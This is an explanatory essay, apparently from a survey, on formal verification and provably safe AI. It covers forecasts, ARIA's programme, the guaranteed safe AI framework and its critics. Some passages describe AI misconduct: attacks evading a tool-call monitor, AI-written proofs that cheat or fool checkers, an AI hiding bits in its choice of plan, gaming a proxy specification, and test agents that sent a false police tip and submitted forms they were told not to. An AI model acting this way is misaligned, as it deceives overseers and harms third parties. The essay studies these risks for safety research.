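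Harmful text is harder still. LEANGUARD checks only tool calls, and attacks that worked through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, down from 41.0% without it. In medical tests, some attacks made the agent ignore a patient's allergies or give a false diagnosis without making any forbidden tool calls. To block such replies, a monitor would need a formal rule for which medical advice is wrong, and probably no one could write one.

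## Forecasts of cheap proof

Since 2023, researchers, companies and funders have made many predictions about what AI will do for verification. Some concern the cost of proving that a program meets an existing specification. Others concern whether engineers will use proofs in ordinary software. The most ambitious concern guarantees for AI systems themselves. A forecast of one kind can come true while the others fail. Proofs could become almost free while most companies still ship unverified code. A warehouse could also run on fully verified software while nobody could prove anything useful about the language model directing it.

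### The price of a proof

In December 2025, Kleppmann gave three reasons to expect verification to become mainstream. AI would make it far cheaper. AI-generated code would need verification so that people could stop reviewing it by hand. And the precision of proof checkers would make up for the unreliability of language models.

The first reason concerns cost. Verifying seL4 took about half a person-day per line of code, and for most software that much work would cost more than the bugs are expected to. Users often bear the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for a proof. Kleppmann found it easy to imagine AI fully automating the proof work within a few years, after which the main difficulty would be writing the right specification.

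A year later, the price of proofs has fallen much as Kleppmann expected. Proofs about small programs now cost a dollar or two, and even the xv6 proof cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions. Proofs of whole systems are not yet fully automated, since people had to guide the xv6 agents throughout.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. This was roughly right, as agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. They also thought that in two years a tool might need only an afternoon to turn a specification into verified software for controlling an industrial process. So far that speed is realistic only for small programs or weak guarantees, such as the proof that FrodoKEM is free of run-time errors.

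One optimistic scenario for 2025 did not happen. In it, developers fine-tune Meta's Llama 4 to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities rapidly disappear. Instead, AI has mostly helped people find vulnerabilities. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, in one month of 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs that Claude Mythos and other models had helped find, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

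*The changing role of finite-state model checking*, from August 2026, describes that summer's improvements in automated proving as "fairly astonishing". It suggests that theorems about software suit AI because they usually need many tedious steps but little deep mathematics. Engineers can now pay a company for a decent chance at a proof that their system is correct, though they probably won't understand the proof.

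Forecasting sites have asked the related question of whether AI will be able to convert arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* gave an 85% chance of this happening before 2030. Manifold, where people bet play money, has a similar question based on a claim by the AI critic Gary Marcus that AI will not manage this in 2029. To count, an AI must be able to convert at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post on the preprint server arXiv that year. Neither deadline has passed, but 85% looks too low now that agents have formalised the classification of finite simple groups.

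### How much a faster prover helps

An undated essay, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, makes the most precise forecast of what cheaper proof would allow. It assumes that effort grows with the square of code size, and starts from 20 person-years for seL4's roughly 10,000 lines. If AI speeds up the work by a factor of s, then verifying n lines takes

20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years.

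The essay sets the upper limit for a major project at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. By this formula, the largest program within the limit has about 190,000 lines without AI, 610,000 with a tenfold speed-up and 1.9 million with a hundredfold speed-up. The essay rounds these to 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million. Because effort grows with the square of program size, a prover that is a hundred times faster can handle a program only ten times larger. Today's Linux has about 40 million lines and would need a speed-up of more than 40,000-fold.

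According to the essay, verification would most plausibly become three to ten times faster over the next few years, unless someone made a major effort to accelerate it. The essay therefore recommended projects well below 500,000 lines.

The xv6 project provides a rough check on the forecast. The formula gives almost nine person-years for a program of that size, about 15 times the seven person-months it took. Counting only the 11 person-years spent on proofs specific to seL4 lowers the ratio to about eight. The xv6 proof also covers several processor cores and goes down to machine code, so the upper end of the forecast had probably been reached by October 2026.

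The essay also expressed doubt about how much AI would help with conceptual problems such as verifying concurrent systems. Agents have now helped verify a concurrent kernel, although they used a logic that people had spent years developing. The forecast for large systems depends on whether verification effort still grows with the square of code size when agents do the work, and one project of one size can't show that.

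### A bet on false proofs

Easily produced proofs are worth little if an AI can fool the checker. After the false Collatz proof of July 2026, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet $256 on whether this will become a serious problem, on terms set out in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-written Lean proof that meets two conditions. It must pass an automatic comparison with the intended statement, and experienced Lean programmers must discuss it for at least 48 hours before finding the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong specification.

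Max expects AI companies to train models heavily on Lean proofs, and such training regularly produces models that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would expose a false proof quickly because they can inspect it in many ways. The Collatz proof, for example, depended on a malformed definition that produces an error when someone writes it out as ordinary source code. The bet runs until 2027.

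### Will engineers use cheap proofs?

In May 2026, traders on Manifold gave a 17% chance of "yes" to *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, a question based on Kleppmann's prediction. Few people had traded, and the question measures adoption poorly because it resolves "yes" only if a language made mainly for verification, such as Lean or Dafny, enters the top ten of the TIOBE index of popular programming languages. Verification could spread widely without Lean becoming popular if other projects follow the example of Microsoft's SymCrypt, which engineers write in ordinary Rust while the proofs are in Lean.

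Experience gives better reasons for doubt. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of the encryption protocol TLS, but few people use it. The cyber-resilience essay points out that programs written for OpenSSL, the popular unverified alternative, would need rewriting to work with miTLS. CompCert can produce slower programs than other compilers because nobody has verified some of their optimisations. Even the style of automatically generated code was an obstacle when Firefox adopted HACL*.

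The essay predicts that AI will help with many of these problems, for example by matching existing interfaces and updating proofs when code changes. It is less optimistic about organisations that avoid changing working software, such as operators of critical infrastructure. It also predicts too little investment in free software, because everyone benefits from a verified library while its maintainers do most of the work.

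Even if proofs become easy to produce, getting people to adopt verified software can remain a problem. The essay suggested the library zlib as a target. Verifying its 55,000 lines would take about 60 person-years by the essay's formula, even with a tenfold speed-up. Agents avoided that work by writing a new version in Lean in about two months, but anyone who wants the benefit of the proof has to replace a library that already works.

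Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* (2026) argues that "AI makes proof abundant" and that the remaining bottlenecks are in the infrastructure around proofs:

- Programming languages need complete formal definitions. Researchers have dozens of incompatible ones for C alone.
- Compilers and tools that translate between languages need proofs that they preserve a program's meaning.
- Verification tools need common foundations, so that engineers can combine proofs made with different tools.

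If one team verifies a warehouse controller and another verifies the operating system under it, but they use different definitions of the C language, both proofs may be valid without showing that the controller works on that operating system. Galois sells verification, so it has a commercial interest in both its optimism and its list of unfinished work. The xv6 project still supports part of Galois's diagnosis, because it depended on an existing formal model of the processor.

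### The case for testing

Some doubts would remain even if proofs took no effort to produce. Most programs have no written specification, so in practice the code is the only full description of what they do. AI can draft a specification from a description in English, but no proof can show that the draft matches what the person meant.

Some properties are also much easier to measure than to model. A program's speed depends on caches and on how the processor predicts which instructions come next, and these differ between machines. An engineer who wants to know which of two sorting programs is faster on a particular computer can run both, whereas proving the answer would require a detailed model of that computer.

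Testing also helps with proofs. When a prover fails, the theorem may be false or the prover may have failed to find a proof, but one failed test shows that the theorem is false. QuickChick, which tests theorems on random inputs, is one of Rocq's most popular packages.

Testing can also supplement proof when verified code is slow. Some proof systems define each whole number as the successor of the one before, which makes proofs easier but means that adding a million to a million can take about a million steps. Engineers can verify a simple, slow version of a program, write a fast version for customers, and compare their outputs on millions of random inputs. If the outputs match, that is strong evidence that the fast version is correct, though not a proof.

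*The changing role of finite-state model checking* predicts a split between formal proofs and deterministic simulation testing. In deterministic simulation testing, the tester controls everything that could make two runs of a program differ, such as timing and network delays, and can therefore replay any failure exactly. The tester can also save a promising state and continue from there. If a bug appears only when four bytes all have the right values, guessing them together can take 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, attempts. If the program visibly changes its behavior after each correct byte, saving progress reduces this to at most 256 × 4 = 1,024 attempts.

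The company Antithesis sells this kind of testing, but free tools are immature. Systems like Antithesis's also run everything on one processor core, so they can miss bugs that occur only on several cores. Emulating the processor could in principle avoid this, but one such emulator at Microsoft made programs about 100 times slower.

### ARIA changes its plan

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research funder ARIA, had to revise its plans because forecasts turned out wrong. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs against a formal specification.

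The programme had set aside £18 million for training specialised AI to use its verification tools. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the competition and put the money into the tools instead. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and thought the competition would more likely than not have ended without a winner.

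ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical systems such as energy grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Customers have much less reason to want a gatekeeper if they can already use a powerful model without one.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

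ARIA had therefore underestimated AI's ability to do the technical work and expected more agreement than there was on how to use it. AI progress made proofs easier to produce, but it also made powerful models available before anyone had built a gatekeeper for them.

The new plan still includes neural networks that control physical systems. Ammann accepts that it may be infeasible to find an ordinary proof that a network keeps a power grid stable, and hopes to train neural certificates instead. The programme ends in late 2027. One of its open questions is whether the models that write the proofs will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

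### Guarantees for AI systems

The boldest forecast is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argued that it would soon be technically feasible to build artificial general intelligence that provably meets human requirements. AI would write the proofs, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, would help make the systems verifiable.

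The forecast gave no date beyond "soon", but three years later only its prediction that AI would write proofs has come true. The largest language model in the verification experiments described earlier has 355 million parameters, and its certificates cover only tiny changes to individual texts. Some supporters of formal methods now promise less. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* recommends verification as a defence against AI-assisted hacking and explicitly does not claim that it solves AI safety in general.

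Developers can avoid verifying a network by having it write an ordinary program and a proof for each task, then running only the program. Tegmark conjectures in *Provably Safe AI* (2025) that as networks become more intelligent, more of their knowledge can be extracted in this form. If so, more capable AI could be easier to control. Coding agents support the idea for tasks that people already solve with programs. But nobody has extracted a comparable program for understanding arbitrary email, and critics expect an AI restricted to proved programs to be hopelessly uncompetitive in many areas.

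In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's proposals, one sceptic offered bets of up to $10,000, at up to ten to one, that some of them would fail. Another participant staked $1,000 against the sceptic's $10,000 on one proposal, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The sceptic wins if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working locks by the end of 2026. If the locks exist by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one. A lock is far simpler than an AI system, but the bet tests whether engineers can describe a physical object well enough for a proof to withstand a clever attacker.

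### Do forecasters underestimate verification too?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

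Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In January 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, though that question was stricter because it also required publication in a journal. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. An AI-written proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared in November.

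These errors are a good reason to distrust forecasts that proofs will get cheaper slowly, but a weaker reason to expect rapid adoption. Todd found that most forecasters had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, so they underestimated what AI could do more than how quickly it would change the economy.

Guarantees about AI systems have so far improved more slowly than AI provers have. Between May and October 2026, AI provers went from failing most VeriContest proofs to completing them all, although the later model had more attempts. The returning verifiers for neural controllers settled hardly any new tasks that year. Progress on image networks was faster than on controllers but slower than on VeriContest.

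AI provers have probably improved partly because proof checkers give developers an unlimited supply of reliable feedback. Dalrymple expects companies to also use ARIA's tools for training, which would improve provers further. A proof checker can't provide this feedback for "never endanger a person" until someone has turned it into a formal statement. AI progress also enlarges the systems that need verifying. The xv6 operating system stays the same size as provers improve, but each new generation of models can do things that no earlier specification covered.

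AI could still speed up this work by helping people build better network verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck. Easier proof will also help directly wherever an agent's task can be given to an ordinary program, or its actions can pass through one. A forecast that AI will soon make the network itself verifiable must also assume that a short proof exists and that people can state what it should prove.

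## Arguments about specifications and the outside world

Many critics think that capable agents would be unverifiable even if AI could effortlessly prove any true statement about a program, because people would still have to define harm and describe the world in which the agents act. The most developed proposal for doing both is guaranteed safe AI, a framework that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) presented in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

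### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model.
- The verifier checks whether an output meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

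The AI proposes an action, which goes ahead only if the verifier approves it, so the AI can remain a black box. The verifier needs hardly any world model to check a rule about the action alone, such as "no payments above $100", but to check a rule about results, such as "nobody gets hurt", it needs one that covers everything relevant to the result.

When the robot with the backup brake is moving at 2 metres per second, it may speed up only if the nearest fixed obstacle is more than 2.41 metres away. People move, so the world model also needs an assumption about them. It can assume only that nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, without predicting where each person will go, but the verifier must then allow for every path within that limit. The robot may need 2.2 seconds to stop, and a person can cover 4.4 metres in that time, so the required distance rises to 6.81 metres. This guarantee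 covers every walking person, but it keeps the robot slow in a busy aisle and no longer holds if somebody runs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. These are examples from their scales:

| Part | Weak version | Intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
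| Specification | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An estimate that would become exact with unlimited computation | A proof short enough for people to read |

The framework also allows for mistakes in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps. But a robot that checks its surroundings ten times a second takes 864,000 steps a day, which lowers the bound for a whole day to about 42%.

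Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before each extension. This makes each proof easier, but the risk of an unnoticed modelling error still adds up over the day. ε also has to come from measurement or judgement, since no proof can show how often a model differs from reality.

### Proofs about models

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, so a proof can cover only a simplified model of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer.

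Dickson also argued that even perfect rules would be useless without detailed data about the starting conditions. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of roughly a millionth of a human brain took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 billion terabytes.

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in it. Proofs also don't require a simulation of every detail. Omohundro's example is a weight that swings back and forth on a spring. If the weight has mass m, velocity v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then the energy

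E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight never gets farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. This covers all future time, and it needs only an upper limit on the energy, not the exact starting position. Engineers can deliberately build systems that have such proofs, which is also the main reply to arguments from Rice's theorem.

The reply is convincing for springs and for much of what engineers build, but less so for living things. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

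*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the framework's supporters, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. The defence also describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but treating it as three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. However, the defence acknowledges that this substitute has no proven limit on its error. That matters more in a safety proof than in table tennis, because a similar error could kill someone.

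Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might propose, not just the one working plan an attacker needs. The AI's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and writing down a world model at least makes them explicit. A monitor can then watch for signs that an assumption is false and switch to a backup. This is a good reason to write down a world model, but the result is still not a proof about the world. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, likewise argues that a proof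 of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

### Harmless DNA

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should refuse to operate without a proof of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, estimated that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and the proof would also require quantum chemistry.

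The defence of guaranteed safe AI responds that a program could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole body, by checking whether the virus can enter a human cell. The program would compare every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. If a virus had 30 proteins and cells displayed 3,000 kinds, there would be 90,000 pairs to check. For each pair, the program would model a patch of cell surface with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair lets the virus in, it can't infect anyone.

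Like most conservative rules, this test would also reject useful sequences, such as some gene therapies that work by entering cells. A bigger problem is that the test covers only part of the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which also excludes sequences that could help produce toxic chemicals. The test can miss these because a poison doesn't have to infect a cell. The test is also sound only if the program never misses a dangerous pair. According to the defence itself, the overall plan is too hard for current technology.

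An even narrower rule is practical. A machine could refuse any sequence that matches a fixed list of known pathogens, and engineers could prove that its software always applies the list. Dalrymple and colleagues count machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easy early targets. Such a proof would be valuable against someone trying to recreate smallpox, but useless against a new virus that an AI had designed to be unlike anything on the list.

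### Can verified systems compete?

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies would keep using neural networks for those tasks, and the risks would remain. Restricting AI to writing tools doesn't solve this either, because a user can turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that action out and repeats.

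This is a strong objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to run verified programs instead of neural networks. They reply that ordinary software could run what networks have learned just as efficiently, but someone still has to extract it from the networks.

The objection is weaker against guaranteed safe AI, which can keep the network and verify the actions it proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI. But chess is an unusually favourable example, because its rules are complete and never change. Developers could also reuse a world model and a specification for each new AI instead of building new ones. The verified system must still reject every action it can't prove safe, though, and competitors without a verifier can take those actions.

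### What a general agent should do

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm, makes a different objection in *Are there lessons from high reliability engineering for AGI*. Engineers who build very reliable devices know exactly what each device should do in every situation that matters. A sensor, for example, must report a quantity every few milliseconds and keep noise within a set limit. Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI that founds and runs companies as Jeff Bezos did. Such an AI would be valuable because nobody has to tell it what to do. In 1994, nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business, because nobody had invented that kind of business yet.

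Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to make a specification precise enough, even if it only lists what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Laws use words like "reasonable", which courts interpret differently. Byrnes suspects that a specification would have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, but doesn't know how to write one.

Some harms can be much easier to define than good behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro note that "nobody can log in without valid credentials" is easy to state formally, and Dalrymple and colleagues give remote off-switches and chips that work only in certain places as further examples. A specification for a whole system can also be simpler than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision formally, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like in a camera picture.

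These partial specifications would help even with Byrnes's company-running AI, for example by keeping it out of other people's computers, but they wouldn't make it safe. The defence of guaranteed safe AI accepts a similar limit. It recommends the framework for power grids and supply chains, where science provides good models, but describes it as a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended, and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

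Even a good partial specification leaves the AI some freedom. If a million delivery plans all pass the verifier, the AI can send about 20 bits of hidden information through its choice of plan, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The defence suggests requiring a proof that the approved answer is the only acceptable one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This may work for a mathematical problem with one solution, but it is unlikely to work for a business plan, because many different plans can be acceptable.

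Another risk is that an AI may satisfy an approximate specification without achieving its purpose. Suppose "no reported injuries" stands in for "no injuries". The two usually coincide, but an AI that searches hard for ways to meet the target may find that discouraging reports is easier than preventing accidents. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. This gives the AI less reason to exploit a flawed specification but doesn't correct the flaw.

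### From intentions to formal statements

Intent formalisation automatically translates what a person wants into statements a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) illustrates the need for it with the request "remove duplicates". Given the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every repeated number and return [1, 3, 4]. Either program could be proved to meet its specification and still not do what the person wanted.

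Software can't prove that a formal specification matches what a person meant, but it can test the specification against examples, as Lahiri (2024) proposed in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*. The specification should accept correct results and reject altered versions of them. One AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists required each element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but the automatic test exposed a gap, since an empty result always satisfies it.

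Software can also prompt users to clarify what they want. TiCoder, for example, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs for which their results differ, and has the user pick the right result. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. 3DGen, a more formal system, has turned written standards into verified programs for reading 20 network data formats.

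Most of these results concern small, self-contained programs. Lahiri lists scaling up to real systems, with their side effects and changing state, among the open problems. TiCoder also relies on users recognising the right answer. They can do that for a short list of numbers, but not for the long-term effects of a new chemical or an unfamiliar business strategy.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a murder, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026).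 Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Proving that the model followed its instructions would not have prevented this, because filling in a form is a plausible example task for that page. The table lists some rules that Anthropic could have used a verifier to enforce instead.

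| Rule | Would it have stopped the tip? | What else it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Never send the police a false statement | Yes, if the verifier could tell that the statement was false | Almost nothing useful |
| Never submit a form to a .gov address | No, because this police site has a .com address | Online tax returns and permit applications |
| Never submit a form to a police site | Yes, given a complete list of police sites | Passing on a real witness's tip |
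| Never submit a form without a person's approval | Yes, if the person read it carefully | Working unattended |
| Never submit factual claims that no user supplied | Yes, if the verifier could trace where every claim came from | Reporting facts that the agent discovered itself |
| Never send anything to a live website | Yes | Nearly all online work |

The first rule comes closest to what people want but is the hardest to check. The last is the easiest, since engineers can disconnect the test computers from the internet without defining honesty or police work. In its October report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic said it had suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations. That rule is reasonable for tests, which can use copies of websites, but a company can't apply it to an assistant it sells for booking flights.

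A rule about consequences could have let the false tip through. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. A check that used a very accurate world model might have predicted this and approved the form, because no detective would lose any time. A more cautious model, which assumes that detectives read every tip, would be less accurate but lead to a better decision.

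Anthropic disclosed a second incident, in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. That requirement was already fairly precise, so a program that blocked submissions could have enforced it. The police tip is harder because, although "no false tips" is easy to write after the event, someone would have had to think of a suitable rule beforehand. A rule broad enough to stop harms that nobody has thought of will usually also stop a lot of useful work.

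### What better AI would change

Better AI should weaken the objections that are mainly about labour. It can draft models of machines and software, search the scientific literature for facts, and look for cases where two versions of a specification disagree. It could have asked Anthropic's staff whether a test agent should be allowed to contact the police, and they would have known the answer. AI review might also have caught some of the specification errors in the SPARK project, where the published standard already stated the right order for the data. More systems should therefore get good formal models, especially those that people design.

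Dickson doubted that this help would arrive in time. Experts had already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, so expert-level AI might not be enough, and much more capable AI could already be dangerous. Recent progress in writing proofs is only partial evidence against Dickson, because a proof checker can't correct a model of the human body. Someone has to compare the model with measurements of human bodies, and some effects take years to appear.

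The objection about starting conditions will therefore weaken more slowly than the one about missing rules. For some systems it may not weaken at all, because small errors in the data grow until prediction becomes impossible. Conservative limits like the one on walking speed can avoid this problem, but they have to forbid more actions to do so.

People will also still have to decide what counts as harm. AI can show them the consequences of a definition, but it can't settle their disagreements by proof. If AI writes the world model as well, that model becomes part of the trusted base, and someone has to check it. This is why the defence of guaranteed safe AI calls for models that people can audit. Auditing will be difficult if the models are long.

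Byrnes's objection may get stronger as AI improves, because more capable agents change the world that the specification describes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise developers to assume it will. A web agent will increasingly deal with other companies' agents, and its world model may need updating each time one of those companies releases a new version of its agent.
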